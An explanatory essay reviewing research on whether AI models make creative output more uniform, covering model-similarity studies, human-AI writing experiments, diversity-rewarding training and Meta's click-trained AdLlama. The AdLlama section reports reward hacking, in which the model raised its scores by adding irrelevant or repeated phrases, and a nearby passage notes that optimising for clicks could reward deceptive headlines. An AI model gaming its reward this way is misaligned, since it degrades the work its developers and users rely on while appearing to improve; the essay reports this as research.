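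Adding people to the chain can change the outcome. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged 25 positions in a grid and had the participants in each round choose a story from their neighbours and elaborate on it. Every network began with the same story, about a man locked out of his house while his cat plays with the key. Over 25 rounds, stories in networks of GPT-4o agents grew more alike and drifted towards cosmic themes. Networks that were half human started out less varied but became the most varied by the end, as people retained the man and his key while the AI kept introducing new material. Human-only networks were the least varied overall, perhaps because their stories stayed so close to the original.

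Using several AI models instead of people may not have the same benefit. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding models or languages to a translation chain often increased distortion. More distortion does not necessarily mean more uniformity, though, because chains that garble a text in different ways could make a culture more varied.

How varied the stories are also depends on which part of the work people do. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided story writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent at each stage. Stories written entirely by AI were less varied than those written entirely by people, though readers rated them as more creative. The team then gave people a single role and left the rest to AI. Human planning increased variety, which lasted through all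 the later AI stages, and the stories remained as creative as those written by AI alone. Human revision also increased variety but made the stories less creative. People who only drafted or reviewed added much less variety.

A LinkedIn writer might reverse-engineer successful posts by asking a chatbot what they have in common, then have it draft one. The chatbot does the planning and she reviews the result, which is one of the less useful roles for a person. She would probably do more for variety by deciding what to say herself and letting the chatbot write it up.

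## How similar the outputs of AI models are

A chatbot that many people use to plan their posts narrows what they publish only if it gives different people similar plans. Writers also use different chatbots, so the narrowing depends too on whether models from different companies produce similar plans. If they do, a writer who reverse-engineers successful posts with one company's model starts from much the same ideas as a writer who uses another's.

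### Models and people on creativity tests

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 AI models and 102 people. In the alternative uses test, test-takers list creative uses for a common object, such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a word such as "snow" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each time giving the next word that comes to mind. In the divergent association task, they name ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible.

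The researchers scored answers for originality with an automated measure of distance in meaning. They then measured the difference between participants' answers to the same test as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This comparison used only seven models, each from a different company, because related models might be unusually alike.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
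|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Divergent association | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Models and people gave about equally original answers, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Someone who reads a single answer can't see this similarity and may reasonably conclude that the chatbot is creative.

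Some of the gap in the alternative uses test may come from format, since models at first described each use in more words than people did. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt to bring the lengths closer, then compared only one-word uses. The models' answers were still closer together than people's (0.71 compared with 0.85), but the gap was half as large. Format is less likely to explain the gap in the divergent association task, where models and people both list ten single words.

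Some of the human participants, recruited online, may have used AI themselves. That would have made their answers more alike and understated the gap between people and models. But people in studies from before chatbots were common gave answers about as varied as these participants did.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Lists of words are very different from posts and advertisements. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

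In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, though one company makes both Qwen models.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. They originally reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

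Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They collected 750 answers and had an AI model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many less common images also appeared, including glaciers, candles and trains. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors.

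The team also labelled answers from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90.2% of these, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. So the second cluster largely disappears when one reads the answers instead of looking at the plot. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, a two-dimensional plot captured only 25–41% of the variation between answers, so it can make the answers look simpler than they are. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe "two visually prominent regions" in the plot.

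This correction does not make the models look more varied, because one dominant metaphor is a narrower result than two equally common ones. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all 750 answers, but 1.9 among the 617 that gave a single metaphor. Many of the less common metaphors came from five models that tended to list several options. Such a list gives the user a real choice, but only if she considers the options other than the river.

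### What a similarity score needs for comparison

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a language, and usually have a similar length and tone, so their embeddings will be close even if their ideas differ.

As a point of reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different requests had a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a prediction of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would be more alike than that, including answers by two people who had never met.

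Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter comparison from the original study's data, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found these pairs in two ways, by having an AI model label the ideas and by grouping the embeddings into clusters.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
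| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (AI labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (original study) | Not reported | 61% |

Pairs in the original study passed the threshold about three times as often as pairs with different AI labels (61/20) and about twice as often as pairs from different clusters (61/32). So some convergence remains, but much of a high score comes from both answers responding to the same request.

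Even the stricter comparison includes only models' answers, so it cannot show whether people's answers would be more varied. People, too, have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that AI had written most of what they received and did not use the answers. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the Artificial Hivemind, but say they have not settled whether it is real.

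Another of the original measurements also lacks a human baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. The number would be 1 if a single model had written all 50, and about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

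### One-word answers

Exact matching avoids the difficulty of interpreting embeddings. For the October 2026 version of *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." He gave each model every prompt eight times and counted identical words.

"Oak" made up 95% of the trees the models named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When Parikh asked the models simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree on the next one. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

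For 20 of the categories, Parikh also compared the models' answers with those from surveys of US undergraduates around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The largest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others. In 14 categories with full data, counting one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

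The two groups did slightly different tasks, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. But the gap is large, and suggests that consulting several chatbots adds little variety. In a category where the top answer has an average share, three chatbots would all give it about a third of the time (0.69³), compared with about 5% for three students (0.36³).

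"Oak" remained at 95% when Parikh removed the one-word limit, so the limit did not cause the models to agree on it. The limit did affect names. Without it, the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. A single word also leaves out what a writer does with an idea, and two posts about oaks can have little else in common.

Researchers disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the alternative uses test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from the Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The team did not control for answer length, so changes in it could explain part of either fall.

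Parikh found no clear trend across developers once he compared models of similar size. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba moved towards the common answers over successive releases, but some of Anthropic's recent models moved away from them.

### Where the similarity comes from

The simplest explanation for the similarity is shared training data. In *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026), Wenger says that most models learn from "roughly the same data", which developers scrape from the internet. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that developers use similar designs, the same objective of predicting the next token, and overlapping post-training methods.

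Researchers can partly separate these causes with open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested such copies of four models on the Hivemind requests. Each model's answers were already very similar to one another after the first stage of post-training, which uses example responses. Later training on preferences and rewards made them only slightly more similar. This comparison does not need a human baseline because the same models answer the same requests at each stage.

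The example responses could have created the similarity, or they could have brought out tendencies the model already had. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They trained it on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still used certain images repeatedly for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its metaphors for hope were more varied.

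They then added one metaphor on each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48–92% of its answers, depending on the topic. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. The model began using an implausible metaphor only after the team had repeated it five to seven times. In this experiment, a few examples strengthened the model's existing tendencies far more easily than they created new ones.

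Base models can strongly prefer particular metaphors even before post-training, although different models do not always prefer the same ones. When asked to complete a metaphor about time, one base model produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", the same model chose a river 87% of the time. Two other base models given that opening chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

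Fortier and colleagues did not examine the base models' training text. The web now contains many chatbot answers, so some of these preferences may have come from earlier chatbots.

Parikh found a similar pattern across training stages. One base model gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time, which rose to 54% after the first stage of post-training and 57% by the end. Some of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But base models already ranked the most common answer as the most probable of the leading candidates in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

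Word frequency doesn't explain which answers models give most often. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models named a carrot 92% of the time and almost never a potato. If models had chosen among the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the top answer would have averaged 12% instead of 63%.

Post-training still affects how often a model repeats an answer. The base model never chose "serendipity" when asked to pick a word 199 times. It chose the word 14% of the time after the first stage of post-training and 2% after later stages. Of two DeepSeek models descended from the same base model, one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories and the other in only 7.

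Reward models may add to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely when people rated the answers as similar in quality or disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher than the others, training will make the language model favour that answer.

The wording of a prompt also affects how similar the answers are. When Parikh asked models for a gemstone, 30% of answers were "diamond". When he asked a smaller group of models for a precious stone, 88% of answers were "diamond". Writers who paste the same request into their chatbots will therefore get more similar advice than writers who describe their own situations. The LinkedIn writer also pastes in fifty posts of her choice, so her results should differ from those of someone who chose other posts.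 None of these studies tested requests that include examples chosen by the user, so they may overstate how similar the results of reverse-engineering would be.

### Asking for variety

Users can try to get more varied answers by making a model's output more random. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett tested this in the published version of their study, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), by raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the randomness to the model's confidence, and most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method does not show whether other methods,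 such as changing the prompt, would work.

The researchers tested five reworded prompts on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. With it, the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings varied rose from 14 to 45, by one measure. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the share of answers that could not be classified rose from 20% to about 40%. The researchers did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

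Wenger and Kenett had a similar result with the alternative uses test. When they told the models to be bold and original and offered them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between models rose from 0.46 to 0.58, which closed about 40% of the gap with people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal increased the distance slightly, to 0.49. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried 25 prompts on five models, many of them based on established creativity methods such as brainstorming. Simple prompts could make the ideas more original, but different models' ideas remained similar to each other.

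One reason may be that models also treat the same things as unusual. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, their answers included 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". If every writer adds "be original" to the same request, many may get the same alternative.

A general request for variety can also produce wrong answers when only one answer is correct. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked five models for five answers to each of 344 prompts. When asked for variety in general terms on factual questions with a single correct answer, the models gave two different answers on average, so on average at least one was wrong.

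In the team's alternative, the model first identifies the kind of task, then receives an instruction that specifies what should vary. For a story, the instruction asks for changes in elements such as genre, theme and point of view. For a maths problem, it asks for different methods and states that there is only one correct answer. With these instructions, the three commercial models kept to one answer on factual questions. They also produced two or three methods for maths problems, where general prompts had produced only one. In all five models, the task-specific instructions increased meaningful variety on open-ended tasks more than the general prompts did.

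In Jain and colleagues' tests, a general reward model rated the more varied answers clearly lower in quality, but AI judges with a checklist for each task found little difference. The trade-off between variety and quality was more noticeable for the two open models, partly because they identified the kind of task correctly only about half the time, compared with 85% for the commercial models.

These instructions increase the variety among several answers from one model. A person who asks for only one answer gains nothing unless the chatbot picks it at random from several. The LinkedIn writer could ask for five different plans, but if every writer does this and picks the most familiar one, their posts will still be alike.

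### Training for variety

Developers can instead reward variety during training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their method DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a second program groups those that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Its reward is

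reward = quality × diversity.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on the word "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The remaining jokes each score 1. If a bug joke has a quality of 0.9, its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, while one of the other jokes with a quality of 0.8 earns 0.8. Training then favours the other joke, although rewarding quality alone would favour the pun.

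The team trained a small and a large Llama model with DARLING and with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only quality. The table shows how many answers with distinct meanings each model gave on average in a test of variety, and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a reference model's.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Before | 5.28 | 32% |
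| Small | Ordinary | 2.08 | 49% |
| Small | DARLING | 5.49 | 55% |
| Large | Before | 2.95 | 45% |
| Large | Ordinary | 2.31 | 73% |
| Large | DARLING | 4.26 | 80% |

Ordinary training improved quality but reduced variety, by more than half in the small model. So reward training can narrow a model's answers considerably, even though it had little effect in the models Fortier and colleagues tested. DARLING improved quality more than ordinary training did, and it also increased variety. For example, when asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the large model originally recommended Amazon every time. After DARLING, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

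Only someone who can train the model can use this method. Its measure of variety also does not account for the kind of task. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced that measure with AI judges that accounted for what should vary in each task. This increased useful variety further and made it possible to discourage variety during training on questions with one correct answer.

Li and colleagues measured variety within each model, so their results do not show whether different companies' models would become less alike. For example, two models could each learn to recommend the same three wallet shops. DARLING's effect on manipulation depends on what the developer counts as quality. If quality means clicks, and deceptive headlines get the most clicks, DARLING would reward a model for finding many different ways to deceive people.

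## Experiments with people who create with AI help

Similar answers from chatbots lead to similar posts only if people keep much of what the chatbots give them. A writer can use a suggestion unchanged, rework it, or reject it and think of something better. Researchers study what people do in practice by asking some to create with AI and others without it, then comparing how alike the work in each group is.

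### The pooled evidence

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 such studies, with 61 measurements of how AI changed the similarity of people's work, and found that work made with AI was more alike on average. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same studies, reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI has a higher score than a random piece made without it 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

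The result held up when de Rooij and Biskjaer varied their analysis, and it was not explained by publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip.

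*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had earlier pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants, covering the quality of the work as well as its variety. Its measure, g, is also in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Results pooled | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, compared with people | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| Creativity of people with AI, compared with people without it | 21 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
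| Diversity among people with AI, compared with people without it | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

AI made people's work slightly more creative on average. Laypeople gained most (0.65), while academic and business participants showed no clear gain.

The loss of diversity looks much larger here than in the later review, but it rests on six results from four studies with 1,017 people. About 94% of the variation between those results is due to something other than chance, and without the most extreme result the effect shrinks to −0.66. If the true effect varies between settings as much as these results imply, AI would increase diversity in roughly one setting in 16. One of the four studies also seems out of place, since it compared people's short stories with stories by 60 AI models, not with stories people wrote with AI help. Six results are too few for a useful test of publication bias. De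 Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate draws on ten times as many measurements and is the safer of the two.

### Starting from an AI's idea

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Ninety-five wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers could not copy and paste it. Nearly nine in ten of those with access asked for at least one idea. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

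| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness (suitable for readers and publishable) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, out of 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Doshi and Hauser also express the rises in similarity as 10.7% and 8.9%. These are percentages of 8.10 points, the gap between the highest and lowest similarity scores among stories written without AI. They do not mean that the stories became 10.7% more alike. The difference in similarity between stories written with one AI idea and those written with five is well within the margin of error, so the experiment cannot show whether more suggestions lead to more variety.

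The stories became more alike because writers stayed close to GPT-4's ideas. Stories by writers with access to these ideas were about 5% more similar to an AI idea on the same topic than stories by people who wrote alone were.

Writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained the most. When they could use up to five AI ideas, readers rated their stories about as highly as those of the most creative writers, whose ratings hardly changed with AI help. AI improved the weaker stories but did not lead to better stories than the best writers wrote alone, much as Zhong and colleagues assumed in their model.

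### Using an AI's words

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested whether the kind of model affects how diverse the writing is. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five ways to continue the text.

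With either model, writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they asked for one, and the model supplied about a third of the text. But only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much wording these shared with the key points of other essays on the same topic. The average score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, which is 8% higher than for essays written alone.

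The sentences that writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from the text InstructGPT contributed. Tests of AI models on their own also found that post-training made their answers more repetitive. A tool built on GPT-3 might have avoided the problem, but the chatbots people use today have all gone through post-training.

AI suggestions can also move one group's writing towards another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words to 65 of the participants whenever they paused. The first food it suggested was always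 pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

Accepted AI suggestions made up 53% of the text in the Indian participants' pieces and 42% in the Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out which group had moved, the team compared Indians who used AI with Americans who did not, and Americans who used AI with Indians who did not. Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

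Some of the change is easy to see. Indian participants who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows, while those who used AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The change also appeared in emails with no cultural subject. A simple program could identify the writer's country from 83% of the emails written without AI, but only 60% of those written with it.

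When they wrote with AI, the Indian participants used a wider range of words, but their pieces moved closer in meaning to the Americans'. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that AI generally makes wording more varied and ideas more uniform. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, however, InstructGPT made essays less varied in both wording and ideas.

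Agarwal and colleagues' results are less precise than their statistics suggest. The 53 people who wrote without AI produced 2,784 pairs of Indian and American pieces, and the tests treated these pairs as independent even though each person appears in many pairs. The conclusion about direction depends on a gap between two small effects, so confirming it would take a larger study.

### When AI adds variety

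In the experiments so far, people without AI worked alone. Outside the laboratory, they see and copy one another's work, which can make ideas more alike even without AI.

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers from 48 countries to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre. Before answering, each person ranked example ideas by creativity. The control group saw the six latest ideas from earlier participants. The other groups saw examples that included either a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated. Each new answer became an example for the next person, and the researchers started a new chain after every 20 answers.

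In the control group, ideas grew more alike as the chains went on. Their diversity fell by about 7 points over 20 answers, on a scale where 100 means two ideas have nothing in common. When the examples included many AI ideas, diversity rose by about 3 points. Ideas pooled from several separate chains were also more varied. Labels did not change this result, and including only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. However, the ideas were no more creative, according to an automated score that agrees well with human ratings.

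Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people in the human-only chains were converging on one another's ideas, and that ChatGPT's ideas interrupted this. In cultural evolution terms, ChatGPT was an outside source of new variants. Shiiku and colleagues' story networks also ended up most varied when they included both people and AI.

This is strong evidence against the view that contact with AI always narrows what people produce. Holzner and colleagues used the experiment to compare AI's ideas with people's, but left it out of the six results in their diversity average.

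The participants merely saw AI ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for one and built a story on it. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that many more people see AI text than generate it, so seeing it may matter more overall. But ChatGPT could add variety because the other examples came from people. If those people had also been asking ChatGPT, it would no longer have been an outside source of ideas, and the benefit might have disappeared.

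AI can also increase one kind of variety while reducing another. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) took 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college and had an AI model revise each one in three ways. They asked it simply to improve the essay, to strengthen the argument with counterarguments, and to rewrite the essay in its own way.

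Differences in cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, shrank by 70–78%, which might be good news for a teacher if it means that fewer essays are hard to follow. But the essays differed more in how many perspectives they considered. Depth of argument became less varied after revision, but it became more varied when the instructions were more specific. No students took part in the revision, so the results show what happens when people accept an AI's changes without question.

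### After people stop using AI

Convergence may persist after people stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment in which 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without. The students with ChatGPT were more creative over the five days they used it. When they worked without it on the seventh day, and again after 30 days, their creativity was back where it had started, but their work remained more alike.

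*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar effect when an AI model gives people strategies, meaning general ways of approaching a problem. These people produced less varied ideas both while they had the model's help and afterwards. A LinkedIn writer gets something close to such a strategy from reverse-engineering posts. Once she has learned to open with a confession and continue with a list, she can keep doing so without a chatbot.

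Not every study finds a lasting change. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested people on design work and found that short-term AI use did not broadly affect their creative thinking. People new to AI improved at divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, compared with those who had used it before. A person can keep this ability and still have ideas that resemble other people's, so the result does not rule out lasting convergence. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that convergence persists, but they call the evidence preliminary because it comes from only a few studies. The longest gap in any of these experiments is a month, and that experiment had only 61 students, so its result needs repeating.

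### Why each person can gain while the group loses

Suppose ten charities are raising money for victims of the same flood. Each designs its own appeal, which has an independent 20% chance of moving the public. A chatbot then offers all ten the same appeal, which has a 30% chance. Every charity that cares only about whether its own appeal works should accept.

The flood victims need only one appeal to work. If all ten charities design their own, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

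| Charities using the chatbot's appeal | Chance for each of them | Chance that at least one appeal works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 89% |
| 1 | 30% | 91% |
| 5 | 30% | 77% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |

The first charity to use the chatbot helps everyone, because it replaces a weaker idea with a better one. Each later user replaces a separate attempt with a copy, so the overall chance falls. The loss comes from sharing one suggestion. If the chatbot gave each charity a different appeal with an independent 30% chance, the overall chance would rise to 97%.

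Doshi and Hauser compare their results to a social dilemma, in which people who each do what is best for themselves leave the group worse off. If readers rate AI-assisted stories more highly, writers have a reason to use AI, but stories become less varied as more writers use it.

Their experiment shows that both halves of the dilemma can occur, but not that the process continues indefinitely. Each reader rated only six stories, two on each topic, and so had little chance to tire of a plot. Someone who had read a hundred AI-assisted sea adventures might rate the next one as less novel, which would give some writers a reason to return to their own ideas.

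The charities in the example have no such limit on copying, because a copied appeal keeps its 30% chance however many others use it. Whether a real audience limits copying depends on how much of the repetition each person sees. Readers who follow a single profession on LinkedIn may notice that every post has the same structure, but someone who sees one fundraising letter a year would not notice that charities' letters are alike.

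### From one tool to many

Most of these experiments compare a group in which nobody has AI with one in which everybody has the same model. Among the public, only some people use AI. Agarwal and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of partial use. Similarity between Indian and American pieces rose by 0.44 standard deviations when both writers had AI, by 0.22 when only the Indian writer did, and by 0.12 when only the American did. If half the writers in each country used AI, each of these three kinds of pair would make up a quarter of all pairs, as would pairs in which neither writer had AI. The average rise would be (0.44 + 0.22 + 0.12 + 0)/4, or about 0.20, a little under half the full effect.

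People also choose among several chatbots. This should reduce the effect further, though perhaps not by much, since different companies' models give similar answers. The choice of prompt may matter more. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who asked for an idea about the sea sent GPT-4 exactly the same request and could not follow it up. Real users write their own prompts and ask for changes, but they can also paste in whole paragraphs, which the writers in the experiment could not do.

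The experiments are also short, and most use models that are now several generations old. Participants typically spend minutes on a task and never find out how an audience responds. They can't notice that everyone else has written the same thing and try something different. They also can't copy a successful post, which could make their work more alike. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of diversity in essays and artworks that people published after AI tools became common. This makes it less likely that the effect is confined to the laboratory, but they had only a few studies of this kind.

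The experiments show that using the same AI can make people's work more alike, and that the size and direction of the effect depend on how people use it. They do not measure how much public culture has narrowed, and multiplying the effect size of d = 0.334 by the number of chatbot users would not give a meaningful estimate.

These experiments are even less direct evidence about reverse-engineering successful content. Doshi and Hauser offered no reward for popular stories, and Agarwal and colleagues' participants described their favourite food without competing for readers. A writer who wants comments has a defined problem, the kind of task in which de Rooij and Biskjaer found the most convergence. If many writers have the same goal and ask similar models how to reach it, convergence could be greater than in most of these experiments. Writers might reduce it by pasting different examples of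 past successes into their prompts, but none of these experiments gave participants such examples.

None of these experiments measured manipulation either. Readers rated stories as novel, useful or enjoyable, and software scored how similar the texts were, but nobody checked whether the texts misled anyone. To test for both manipulation and narrowing, researchers could give writers a set of past posts with their engagement figures and let them use any AI tool they liked, or none. They could then show the new posts to real readers over several rounds and count the false claims and repeated formats.

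## Training AI on clicks, votes and changed opinions

A company that records how audiences respond can train a model on those records. Everyone who uses the model then gets text shaped by what worked before. Meta has done this for advertisers on Facebook.

### Meta's AdLlama

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions at once. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. The model Meta released with the tool in November 2023 had learned only to imitate examples of good rewriting. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, AdLlama, that also learned from clicks.

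Its training data came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same advertisement. Suppose a bookshop runs one photograph with two texts, and 3.4% of viewers click on one version and 3.0% on the other. The picture, title and targeting are the same, so the difference in clicks is some evidence of which text works better. The team collected about 7 million such pairs, and each text in them had at least 2,000 views. Every pair includes a text that did worse, which avoids the LinkedIn writer's mistake of studying only successes. However, Meta's system decides who sees each version, so the two groups of viewers may also have differed.

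The team used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The probability that text A gets a higher click rate than text B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores 1 point higher than its rival has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only a little better than guessing. But the records are noisy. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click rate gets about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically separates two such texts by about 11 clicks, so even a perfect judge of advertising would often pick the recorded loser.

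The team then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to maximize the average of

score − α × length − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and α and β set the size of the two penalties. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long texts. Even with both penalties, the scores kept rising after irrelevant or repeated phrases had begun to make the texts worse. The language model was exploiting errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. The team dealt with this by using a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose a version from before the decline.

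From February to April 2024, Meta ran a ten-week randomized trial with 34,849 US advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Half got AdLlama, and half got a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

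Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), although they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues at Meta take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could also explain part of the gain in clicks, because they gave the delivery system more versions to choose from.

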